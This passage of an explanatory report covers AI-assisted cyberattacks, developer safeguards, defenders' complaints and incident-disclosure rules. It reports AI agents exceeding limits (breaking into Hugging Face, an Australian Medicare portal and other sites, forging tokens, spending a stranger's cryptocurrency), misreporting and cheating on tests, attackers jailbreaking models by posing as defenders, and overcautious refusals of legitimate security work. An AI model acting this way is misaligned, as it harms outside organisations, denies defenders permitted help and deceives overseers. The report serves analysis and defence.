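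Sending flags to the customer makes sense when someone has stolen its key, because the customer can quickly say whether the traffic is its own. It makes less sense if someone inside the customer's organisation is responsible, unless the flags go to a security team that can act independently.

The arrangement could also make it harder to link accounts. Neither company's announcement explains how its software would connect the accounts used in a campaign like GTG-50029's if each customer held its own records.

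## Which defences are in use, and how well do they work?

AI developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, block some requests, pass others to weaker models and close attackers' accounts. They also give verified security professionals more freedom than other users. These measures don't protect an organisation from an attacker who runs a downloaded model, so organisations also need controls on their own interfaces.

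### Refusals, blocks and weaker models

Developers train models to refuse clearly malicious requests. OpenAI gives the example of stealing credentials. But the model has to recognise the harm to refuse, and GTG-1002's operators got past Claude's training by describing their attacks as defensive tests.

Developers therefore add classifiers that can stop a request even when the model would have answered it. Anthropic blocks some requests outright, including those for ransomware development and mass data theft, according to Guru and colleagues. For dual-use work, Anthropic may send the request to a less capable model, and it lets verified professionals apply for looser restrictions.

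Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* sets out the rules for Fable, the most capable series Anthropic offers to everyone. If a classifier flags a request for an exploit, malware or an attack tool, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. A flagged request sent through the API gets no answer unless the customer has set up a fallback.

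Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have narrower restrictions. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that requests to write exploits, carry out penetration tests or search compiled programs for flaws may go to Opus 4.8 instead. Users can still ask the newer models to search for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. This probably favours defenders, because they usually have their own source code and attackers often have only the compiled program.

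OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, written when GPT-5.3-Codex was current, describes similar rerouting. At the time, users with affected accounts could regain access to the model by joining a verification programme. OpenAI planned to check individual requests rather than accounts in most cases, so that one suspicious request would not restrict a customer's other requests.

Rerouting requests to Opus 4.8 limits what an attacker gains but may not stop the attack. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, but all the intrusions in Anthropic's September report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. An attacker who needs help with an unfamiliar API may manage without the strongest model.

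### Test results and false alarms

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported that one outside tester had sent it harmful single-message requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and avoiding detection. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the tester used 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. Anthropic says its own teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour.

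Amazon researchers found a narrower bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers' method got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of the bypass, the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to the model on June 12. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1.

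Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

These results don't show how Fable would perform against a patient attacker. GTG-1002 spread its work over many accounts and small tasks, which a test of single messages cannot reproduce. The 99 percent figure covers one technique, and the next jailbreak may work differently. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

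Anthropic also reports that it found no malicious hacking on Fable or the related Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026. That is encouraging, but Fable 5 was generally available for only about two of those months, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

#### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. With a wider margin, the classifiers catch more disguised attacks, and a minor jailbreak may unlock only low-risk work. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider margin than any earlier model.

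At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5 fell back to another model in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. The Hacker News pointed out that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on disruption rather than a rate of false alarms. It is also a poor guide to how often security professionals are interrupted. If 4 percent of sessions involved security work, the classifiers could interrupt every one of them and the total could still be under 5 percent. Anthropic tells people who use Fable for routine cybersecurity tasks to expect high fallback rates.

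Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than Fable 5, so Anthropic gave it a wider margin. Anthropic says its safeguards still produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they trigger more often than Opus 5's. But Anthropic defines a false positive as a use that the classifier "is not intended to block", so harmless requests that fall within the margin may not count, even though users experience them as mistakes.

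Developers also need to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic has also invited outside researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws.

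### The November release hold

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Despite the headline, he did not tie the pause to a fixed number of weeks. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

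A more capable model needs stronger safeguards, so the hold is consistent with the good test results from June. A classifier that misses one harmful request in a hundred may be acceptable on a model that adds little to existing tools, but not on one that can find and exploit unknown flaws. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei doesn't say what the standard is or how far the classifiers fell short.

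*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that whether someone can use an AI system for a cyberattack depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Delaying a model's release is the most reliable safeguard against customers misusing it. But a delay doesn't affect models already on sale, including those attackers used in the disclosed cases, or models from other companies.

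### Bans

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and Anthropic banned others that the study left out. A ban stops the work on that account, but it often comes after much of the harm is done. GTG-50029, for instance, had a month to break into political organisations before the ban.

After a ban, attackers can open new accounts, use more stolen keys or change models. Bianco (2026) says in *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's threat research group Talos, that after AI developers banned state-sponsored groups, the groups moved their research to models on their own computers. A ban still delays an attacker and may remove access to a better model, but Bianco doesn't say how much this slowed the groups down.

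### Verified access for security professionals

Anthropic and OpenAI relax their safeguards for security professionals who pass certain checks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, which the company introduced in October 2026. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Conditions and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Identity or business check; two-day target |
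| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Background checks and company-controlled devices; two-week target, currently taking longer |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Review in collaboration with the US government; no target |
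| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Individuals need an identity check and a physical security key |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Separate approval and stronger verification |

Even for approved customers, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data, attacks that knock services offline and any request with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic and OpenAI normally let customers use their access only for internal work. For services to clients, Anthropic can give separate approval and OpenAI has a partner programme.

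Every tier of Anthropic's programme includes Mythos, but OpenAI does not reduce refusals for Blue customers on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Defenders with Blue access therefore have to choose between a newer model with the usual safeguards and an older one that refuses less.

Verified accounts are also attractive to thieves, because a stolen login may give them access to a more compliant model. Both companies have tightened their login rules. Anthropic requires organisations in the programme to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. It will also require a login method that resists phishing, such as a physical key that works only with the genuine website.

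Identity checks alone would be a weak barrier. Anthropic describes how GTG-50020 set up imitation verification sites that relayed victims' details to a real identity check. When a victim completed the check, the criminal captured the verified session. Anthropic doesn't say that anyone has used this method against an AI developer's verification programme.

### The defenders' complaint

Many security professionals say the safeguards obstruct legitimate work. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in their own product. Claude found a flaw that took one line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer also objected to the verification process, which could mean waiting days, handing over an identity document and giving up exemptions from data retention, with no guarantee of approval.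 The engineer added that criminals use models without safeguards.

Cornelißen reported in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) that the post received more than 500 points on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The engineer finished the job with GLM 5.3, a downloadable model.

Anthropic's rules are more permissive than this experience suggests. Cornelißen notes that the usage policy has, since November 12, allowed people to test systems they own or operate, and that a block does not necessarily mean the user broke a rule. Anthropic says users need no verification to review code or patch known issues. It now aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, and organisations with certain exemptions can join without giving up zero data retention.

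The engineer's block may therefore have been an error, but this depends on the model, which the post doesn't name. Anthropic allows Opus 5 to search source code for flaws, but it gives finding vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request that Fable 5's classifiers block.

Verifying users does not fully solve the problem of models refusing legitimate security work. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reports complaints that verified users get a full answer to a request one day and a refusal the next. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, said testers need help with exploits as well as with finding flaws, because a supposed flaw may be impossible to reach in practice and it is very hard to confirm the danger without trying to reproduce it. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat,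 said the restrictions push law-abiding researchers towards downloadable Chinese models.

Refusals do the most harm during an attack. Bianco gives the example of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company's usual cloud-hosted model refused to help investigate, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model. The switch delayed the response, though Bianco does not say by how long.

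Such refusals are hard to avoid because an investigator often has to show the model an attacker's code. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, check files and search results as well as what the user types.

Bianco argues that downloadable models are now nearly as good as commercial ones, so defenders who accept restrictions no longer get a much better model in return. If so, the restrictions also keep very little from attackers. But attackers such as GTG-50020 still seek out commercial models, so the safeguards probably hinder both attackers and defenders to some extent. Verified access is a reasonable compromise if defenders obtain it before an emergency and keep another model ready in case the first one refuses.

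### Credentials that do less and expire sooner

The owner of an interface can start by limiting what each credential allows. For example, a phone app's key for fetching public prices should not open customer records. The criminal group GTG-50014 turned one developer's token into full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. If the token had not let them read other credentials or create new ones, they would probably have got no further than the developer's own work.

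Expiry limits how long a stolen credential works. If an organisation replaces a key every seven days, a thief who steals it at a random moment can use it for about three and a half days on average. This would interrupt a three-week campaign that relies on one stolen key, unless the thief can also steal the replacement, but it would make almost no difference to a three-hour takeover.

A token that expires within minutes gives a thief less time, unless the thief can renew it or use it to create new credentials. GTG-20006 renewed stolen tokens, and GTG-50014 used them to create new credentials. After a theft, the owner therefore has to find and cancel everything the thief created with the stolen credential.

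### Checking every record and limiting volume

An authorization check on every record would have stopped GTG-20006 from collecting tokens for other people's cameras. Before issuing a token for a video stream, the service would check that the caller is on the list of people allowed to watch that camera. Sending requests faster wouldn't help an agent, because the service would check each one. The check doesn't help if a thief has the camera owner's token, because the owner is allowed to watch.

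A volume limit could have slowed GTG-50029, the activist whose agents took about 140,000 records through a political campaign platform's search endpoint. If each search had returned one record and the platform had allowed 100 searches per account per day, the activist would have needed almost four years with one account. With 200 accounts, it would have taken a week, so the platform would also need to monitor total searches across all accounts. If the endpoint required no login, the platform could limit searches only by network address or in total.

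Limits also constrain honest users, such as a campaign worker who needs thousands of records before an election. The platform could set a low default limit and raise it for named staff who explain why they need more.

### Separate approval for payments and exports

Some actions are rare and harmful enough to justify checking with another person first. A company could have interrupted the payment thefts that CERT-In described by holding any change to a supplier's bank details until a second employee had called the supplier on a number already on file. An attacker who controlled one employee's account could not then have completed the change alone.

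Bulk data exports could work the same way. The software provider from which GTG-50014 exported the data of thousands of customers could have required approval from a second administrator, or from each customer, before any export above a certain size. It would also have needed to limit ordinary API calls, because Anthropic says these criminals also removed data through plain bulk downloads over APIs.

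Human approval works only if the person understands the request, and the people who approved GTG-20006's sign-ins did not. A useful approval screen shows who is asking, what they will receive and how much of it. Staff who see dozens of these screens a day will probably start approving them without reading.

### Alerts and decoys

Alerts on unusual sequences of calls could have revealed GTG-1002's agent when it tried stolen credentials on many unrelated systems. A payroll program, for example, normally contacts the same few systems, so it would stand out if its credential were suddenly used on twenty others. The systems' owner can spot this more easily than the AI developer, because the owner knows what each credential is for.

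Such alerts still produce false alarms, for instance when a company updates its software or hires testers. Decoys, which are fake credentials, records or systems, produce fewer because nobody has a legitimate reason to use them. They might have worked against GTG-50014, which tested the keys it found in apps before using them. A company that had hidden a fake key in its app would have received a warning when the criminals tested it, perhaps before they used a real one.

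An agent may be more likely than a person to try a decoy, because testing one more credential takes it almost no effort. But a more capable agent might learn to recognise fakes. Symantec's decoy AI service shows that automated attackers can fall for a decoy and reveal their plans, but not how well decoys protect the real systems around them. Anthropic's September case studies also leave this unanswered, because they describe no victim using a decoy.

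### Is ordinary good practice fast enough?

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen. The disclosed cases support this, since the attackers used familiar methods. But the speed of some attacks is a reason to doubt it. Anthropic reports breaches that took two to three hours, with individual operators handling dozens of victims in parallel.

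Suppose a three-hour attack begins at 2 a.m. and triggers an alert immediately, but no analyst reads the alert until 9 a.m. The attack will have finished at 5 a.m. Even an analyst on duty needs time to understand the alert, confirm that it isn't a mistake and find out which credentials to cancel.

This delay matters much less for controls that act before the system replies. Narrow credentials, record checks and volume limits work equally well however fast the attacker is. An approval rule can also hold a payment or an export until morning. An alert prevents little unless a person or an automated system responds in time. For the most dangerous actions, such as creating a new administrator, the system can suspend the credential automatically and let a person investigate afterwards. A false alarm may interrupt the company's own work, so automatic suspension makes most sense for actions that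 are rare in normal use.

Patching also has to become faster. Monthly updates were once good practice, but they would have left PaperCut's print servers exposed for weeks, and attackers needed only days to exploit them.

#### When the malware keeps changing

Many security products recognise malware by signatures, which are known features of malicious files. GTG-20006's agents weakened this defence by rebuilding any malware that a product had detected. Anthropic adds that some of the group's programs froze the victim's security updates, so the computer would not receive newly published signatures.

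This group was unusually thorough, but many other attackers want similar help. Guru and colleagues found that 64.7 percent of the 832 banned accounts had used Claude to disguise files or information, and 54.9 percent had used it to impair defences. These figures cover what attackers asked for and don't measure how often the results escaped detection.

Signatures remain useful against the many attackers who reuse old tools. To catch malware that keeps changing, defenders can look for behaviour that is harder to alter, such as copying every saved password. Changing the malware also doesn't help an attacker if the server blocks access to other customers' records. Much of GTG-20006's email theft relied on genuine tokens, so a better malware scanner on the victim's computer might not have stopped it.

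#### What the failed attacks suggest

In several campaigns, most targets seem to have avoided a break-in. GTG-1002 broke into only a handful of its targets, and up to 28 of GTG-50029's 42 targets had no confirmed break-in. Some of the organisations that avoided one may have had good controls, but others may have escaped because the attacker lost interest or Anthropic intervened first.

Anthropic does not say which controls the targets had, so these numbers cannot show which controls worked. They do suggest that speed alone does not get an agent into every organisation it attacks. GTG-50020's rapid campaign against AI companies repeated one successful method with small changes. A company that had fixed the weakness it relied on could have stopped the method however fast the agents worked.

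## What do AI developers disclose, to whom, and under what rules?

AI developers largely decide what outsiders learn about attackers who use their models. Some publish selected cases and privately share other details with victims, authorities and each other. California and the European Union require developers to report certain incidents to regulators, and New York will do so from January 2027. But these laws mainly cover harm much greater than any disclosed intrusion is known to have caused.

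### The public reports

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish case studies of misuse. This table compares the ones they published between November 2025 and November 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | Two, ten months apart | At least five | Five, two to four months apart |
| Main subjects | Break-ins, influence operations, surveillance, fraud | Influence operations and scams | Break-ins, malware, other hostile uses of AI |
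| Attribution | Its own labels, plus a suspected state or criminal group where it has evidence | Usually a country, sometimes an organisation | A known group, or a description such as "Chinese-linked" |
| Indicators of compromise | None for GTG-1002, some for the 2026 cases | Some websites and front organisations | Some, mostly for malware |
| Victims' names | Withheld | Some targets of influence operations | Usually withheld |
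| What AI added | Judged by speed, scale and depth | Separates AI activity from other activity | Described case by case |
| Delay before publication | Two months for GTG-1002, up to nine months for the 2026 cases | Often unclear | Roughly six weeks to five months, where Google gives dates |

Anthropic publishes the least often but gives the most detail about break-ins. Its September 2026 report covers operations it stopped from December 2025 onwards, so readers may have waited nine months to learn about the earliest. Anthropic describes the cases as the "most notable and novel" it has found and warns that they aren't typical, so readers can learn little from them about ordinary misuse. The report includes some operators' online nicknames, which other investigators can look for in their own records.

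OpenAI does not appear to have published a case of a customer using agents to break into computer systems since its February 2026 report on scams and influence operations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June, describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. In August, OpenAI disclosed a scam operation in the Cambodian town of Poipet, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Later that month, OpenAI published *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), about a supposed think tank in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, from October, covers one Russian and one Iranian influence operation.

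This doesn't mean that attackers avoid OpenAI's agents. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reported that a novice had breached 14 companies with the help of Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI may have stopped similar attacks without writing about them, or it may have missed them. Its August report does have one advantage over Anthropic's reports. It lists what the operators did with AI separately from what they did without it, so readers can see how much of the campaign depended on ChatGPT. A similar list for GTG-1002 would have answered some questions about what "80 to 90 percent" measured.

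Google's reports draw on a wider range of evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group said its May 2026 edition used activity on Gemini, its own research and Mandiant's investigations of breaches. When a company hires Mandiant after a break-in, the investigators can examine the affected computers and find out what the attacker took, whichever company's model the attacker used. Anthropic normally sees only what passed through Claude. Google can therefore confirm damage more easily, but it may have no record of what the attacker asked the model to do if the attack used Claude or a downloaded model. Mandiant also investigates only break-ins at organisations that noticed them and could pay for help.

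Google's schedule makes its reports more useful to defenders. Its February 2026 edition covered the last quarter of 2025, so the activity it described was roughly six weeks to four and a half months old.

Microsoft mostly reports on AI misuse as part of its general threat research. Its July 2026 account of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks came out about two months before Anthropic described the same method, so readers could compare the two. Microsoft also sued a group of unnamed people in December 2024 over a scheme that used stolen keys to its AI service, and amended the complaint in February 2025 to name four of them. A court filing can be easier to check than a company report because the defendants can contest it.

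Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba do not appear to publish comparable reports about attackers' use of their models. Some of them have less to report, because they can't see what attackers do with downloaded copies. But DeepSeek could report on misuse of its own paid service, and the FBI found that attackers running ARTEX used DeepSeek's models more than any other company's. Anthropic's openness could give readers the false impression that attackers mainly use Claude.

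### Private warnings

Several organisations may need a warning after one intrusion, including the target, the customer whose stolen key was used to pay for the attack, and the maker of any software with a newly discovered flaw. The AI developer can easily find the key's owner, because the owner is its own customer. The target may be harder to identify if it appears in the agent's records only as a network address, perhaps one belonging to a cloud company that rents servers to thousands of businesses.

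Anthropic says it shares its findings "when relevant" with governments, threat intelligence partners and the public. It notified organisations affected by GTG-1002 and coordinated with authorities within about ten days of detecting the group. For the 2026 cases, it says only that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Developers don't routinely publish how many victims they have warned or how long it took to warn them, although they could do so without naming anyone.

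An AI developer that finds a flaw in someone else's software can use coordinated disclosure, which means telling the software's maker privately and giving it time to fix the flaw before the public learns of it. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* allows the company to disclose a flaw publicly if the maker seems unlikely to act, if publication is essential to protect people, or if the law requires it. OpenAI expects to change the policy substantially as software takes over more security testing.

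Developers also warn each other. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. This matters because attackers such as GTG-50020 hold keys for several developers' models and may switch to another company's model if one bans them. The forum has no Chinese members, so it offers no direct way to warn companies such as DeepSeek.

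### When secrecy is justified

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. Publishing the exact instructions from a successful attack could help imitators. Publicity can lead suspects to destroy evidence or move to new servers. Naming a victim that hasn't fixed its systems may attract more attackers and draw attention to the people whose data was stolen.

But each of these reasons justifies withholding only some of the information. Defenders can search old records for the address of a server that the attacker has abandoned, and publishing it teaches imitators little. A live investigation may justify months of silence, but the justification weakens once the investigation ends. Privacy is a reason to withhold names, but not the number of organisations that lost data. More than a year after GTG-1002's campaign, Anthropic could probably publish the number of successful intrusions without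 much risk.

Developers also benefit from choosing which evidence to disclose, because a dramatic case can advertise a model's capabilities and an embarrassing one can drive customers away. Critics of the GTG-1002 report wanted evidence that people outside the company could check. An outside reviewer could provide some assurance without publishing anything sensitive. For example, a government testing institute could read the transcripts in confidence and state whether they support the developer's conclusions.

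### What the law requires

The main reporting duties, as of December 2026, are as follows.

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | Misuse by a customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police if lives are in danger | Only in extreme cases |
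| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Largely the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Only in extreme cases |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and its code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" under the Act, and 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Possibly, if it leads to serious harm |
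| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | Usually 15 days, and less for the gravest incidents | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | Rarely relevant to attackers' agents |

#### California and New York

SB 53 applies to companies that train the largest AI models. It treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack can qualify only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a person approves each stage of an attack, as GTG-1002's operators did, the attack might not qualify, however much damage it causes.

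None of the disclosed intrusions, including the largest data thefts, is known to have come close to these thresholds, so Anthropic probably had no duty to report them under SB 53.

The public would learn little from the incident reports because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, although the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. New York requires reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but it largely adopted California's definition of a reportable incident, so its law will add few reports of misuse.

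#### The European Union

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The harm can be direct or indirect, so an attack by a customer isn't automatically excluded.

GTG-50029's campaign against European political organisations would be a good test of the duty to report, because the activist stole records of people's political opinions. European data protection law exists partly to protect fundamental rights, so Anthropic arguably had to report the campaign. But one could also argue that the AI system didn't malfunction and that the activist, not the developer, violated people's rights. Regulators have not publicly settled the question.

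The code of practice is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to comply with the Act. Developers that don't sign it must comply in some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have signed it, and Meta refused. The code sets reporting deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and fifteen for most other serious harm.

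*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act itself pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse of agents, whereas the code requires extensive measures against it. The paper also notes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The high-risk category covers uses such as education and the administration of justice and is unlikely to include an attacker's coding agent, so Article 73 has little bearing on these attacks. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028.

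#### Who has to tell the victims?

None of these reporting duties requires an AI developer to notify the organisation attacked by the agent. The regulator might warn the organisation, but the two might be on different continents.

Ordinary data breach laws put the main reporting duty on the organisation that held the data. Under EU data protection law, for example, a company normally has 72 hours to notify its regulator after it learns that someone has stolen personal data. If the company hasn't noticed the theft, the AI developer may be the only party besides the attacker that knows about it. A prompt warning from the developer can therefore start the company's 72-hour period.

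### OpenAI's own agents as a test

In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems while working on tasks for the company itself. Nobody had directed them to attack, so these cases are not misuse, but they show how quickly a developer discloses an intrusion when several of the usual obstacles are absent. OpenAI had its own agents' records, had no customer's privacy to protect and was not trying to catch a criminal.

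OpenAI disclosed its models' July break-in at Hugging Face the day after it came to light. It was much slower to disclose that agents had taken over a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had used the wiki as a message board to exchange tips for cheating on OpenAI's tests. In its public statement, OpenAI did not say when it had learned of this.

According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI treated the Hugging Face break-in as a conventional security incident because it affected both companies' security. It considered the wiki episode a case of misalignment, in which an AI system departs from what people intended, and had already documented similar behaviour in its research. This distinction may be useful to researchers, but a website's owner has to clean up the site either way. OpenAI's security team had procedures for notifying outsiders, but its misalignment research was mainly for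 other researchers, so the distinction also left the company without a clear process for notifying the wiki's owners.

OpenAI argued that the industry lacked a standard for disclosing such events. In a post quoted by Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, it wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards". OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, describes what the company will report, how it will decide and what each report will contain. OpenAI released six case reports alongside the framework, all from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

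*OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes later cases. OpenAI had asked models to look up public data, but they broke into live systems, forged access tokens and copied non-public records. Another model ran out of funds during a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report. According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases by October 16, most of them from May or June.

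Outside researchers found some of the incidents first. *Researchers link another hacking campaign to OpenAI agents* (Deutscher, 2026) reported one such discovery on September 11, five days before OpenAI published its framework. On September 24, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) described undisclosed attacks that the research group Transluce had identified on Australian government sites, an American data site and the University of New Mexico. Transluce also found signs that the agents might have attacked a cryptocurrency exchange that same month.

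These discoveries are a strong argument for outside checking. OpenAI had better access to the evidence than anyone else, but together its first six reports were incomplete. It may still have been investigating some of the other cases, and it said it was still notifying organisations that its models had affected in less significant ways. But readers could not tell from the reports how much was missing.

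Pustozerova and colleagues mention recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

#### The Australian Medicare breach

The best-documented delay involves a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

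| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | An internal OpenAI agent, researching medical spending, breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's security staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
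| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |

The agent lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get private data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions sent through the portal's public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, other personal information or credentials.

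OpenAI discovered the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which helps explain the first 54 days of the delay. The next 29 days are harder to justify because, although OpenAI may have needed time to confirm what had happened, the flaw probably remained open to anyone else who found it.

The email also reached the wrong people. OpenAI sent it at 2:42 a.m. to an address where the public can report security flaws, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours. OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability", which means a flaw that someone could use to break in, although it also disclosed in the email that someone already had. A phone call to Australia's national cyber security agency would probably have got a faster response.

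The Australian government was slow too, taking about nine days to get the news from the public inbox to the prime minister's office. The messages show that staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for taking nearly three months to disclose the breach and called it "fundamentally unacceptable", according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The government set up a taskforce and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

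OpenAI's email came later than the American and European deadlines would have allowed, though those deadlines probably didn't apply. Counting from August 12, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on August 15, the EU code's five-day deadline on August 17, and a 15-day deadline on August 27, two weeks before the email. Nobody died or was injured, so SB 53 probably required no report. If it had, the report would have gone to California's emergency office, and Services Australia might still not have been told.

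A developer could take even longer to disclose a breach by a customer's agent, because it would first have to distinguish the attack from permitted security testing and then decide how much of the customer's activity it could share.

### Proposals for reporting agent incidents

Researchers have proposed records that would make agent incidents easier to investigate. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, recommends examining the tools an agent used, its written reasoning and how its developer trained it. Written reasoning can reveal the cause of an incident. In one example, an OpenAI agent's reasoning showed that it planned to cheat on a test by skipping checks of its code. The tools determine how much damage a mistake can do. Another agent, with remote access to its user's computer, changed the system until it no longer worked.

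Pustozerova and colleagues concentrate on attacks against agents, such as hijackings. Drawing on 23 experts, they propose recording the following:

- **Tools and permissions:** what the agent could use and what it did use.
- **Autonomy:** how independently it acted and how independently it could have acted.
- **Memory:** what it read and wrote, in case an attacker planted false information.
- **Delegation:** which agents passed work to others, and which parts of the system trusted each other.

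The same records would help investigators when people direct the misuse. If a record of autonomy had included each human approval, it would have shown how much GTG-1002's operators decided. A record of tool use would have shown which interfaces their agent called. Investigators would also need independent evidence of whether each attack worked, because an agent's own account may be false.

Detailed reports create risks because they could contain stolen personal data, trade secrets or a working description of an attack. The experts also warned that attackers might target the reporting system itself. A sensible design would give the public a short summary and keep the full record for investigators. Pustozerova and colleagues do not resolve how to balance the need to reproduce an incident against the need to protect privacy and intellectual property.

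They also point to the value of near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The Medicare breach nearly fits this description, since the agent apparently reached no patient records. If a law requires reports only after deaths or enormous losses, regulators have few chances to learn from near misses.

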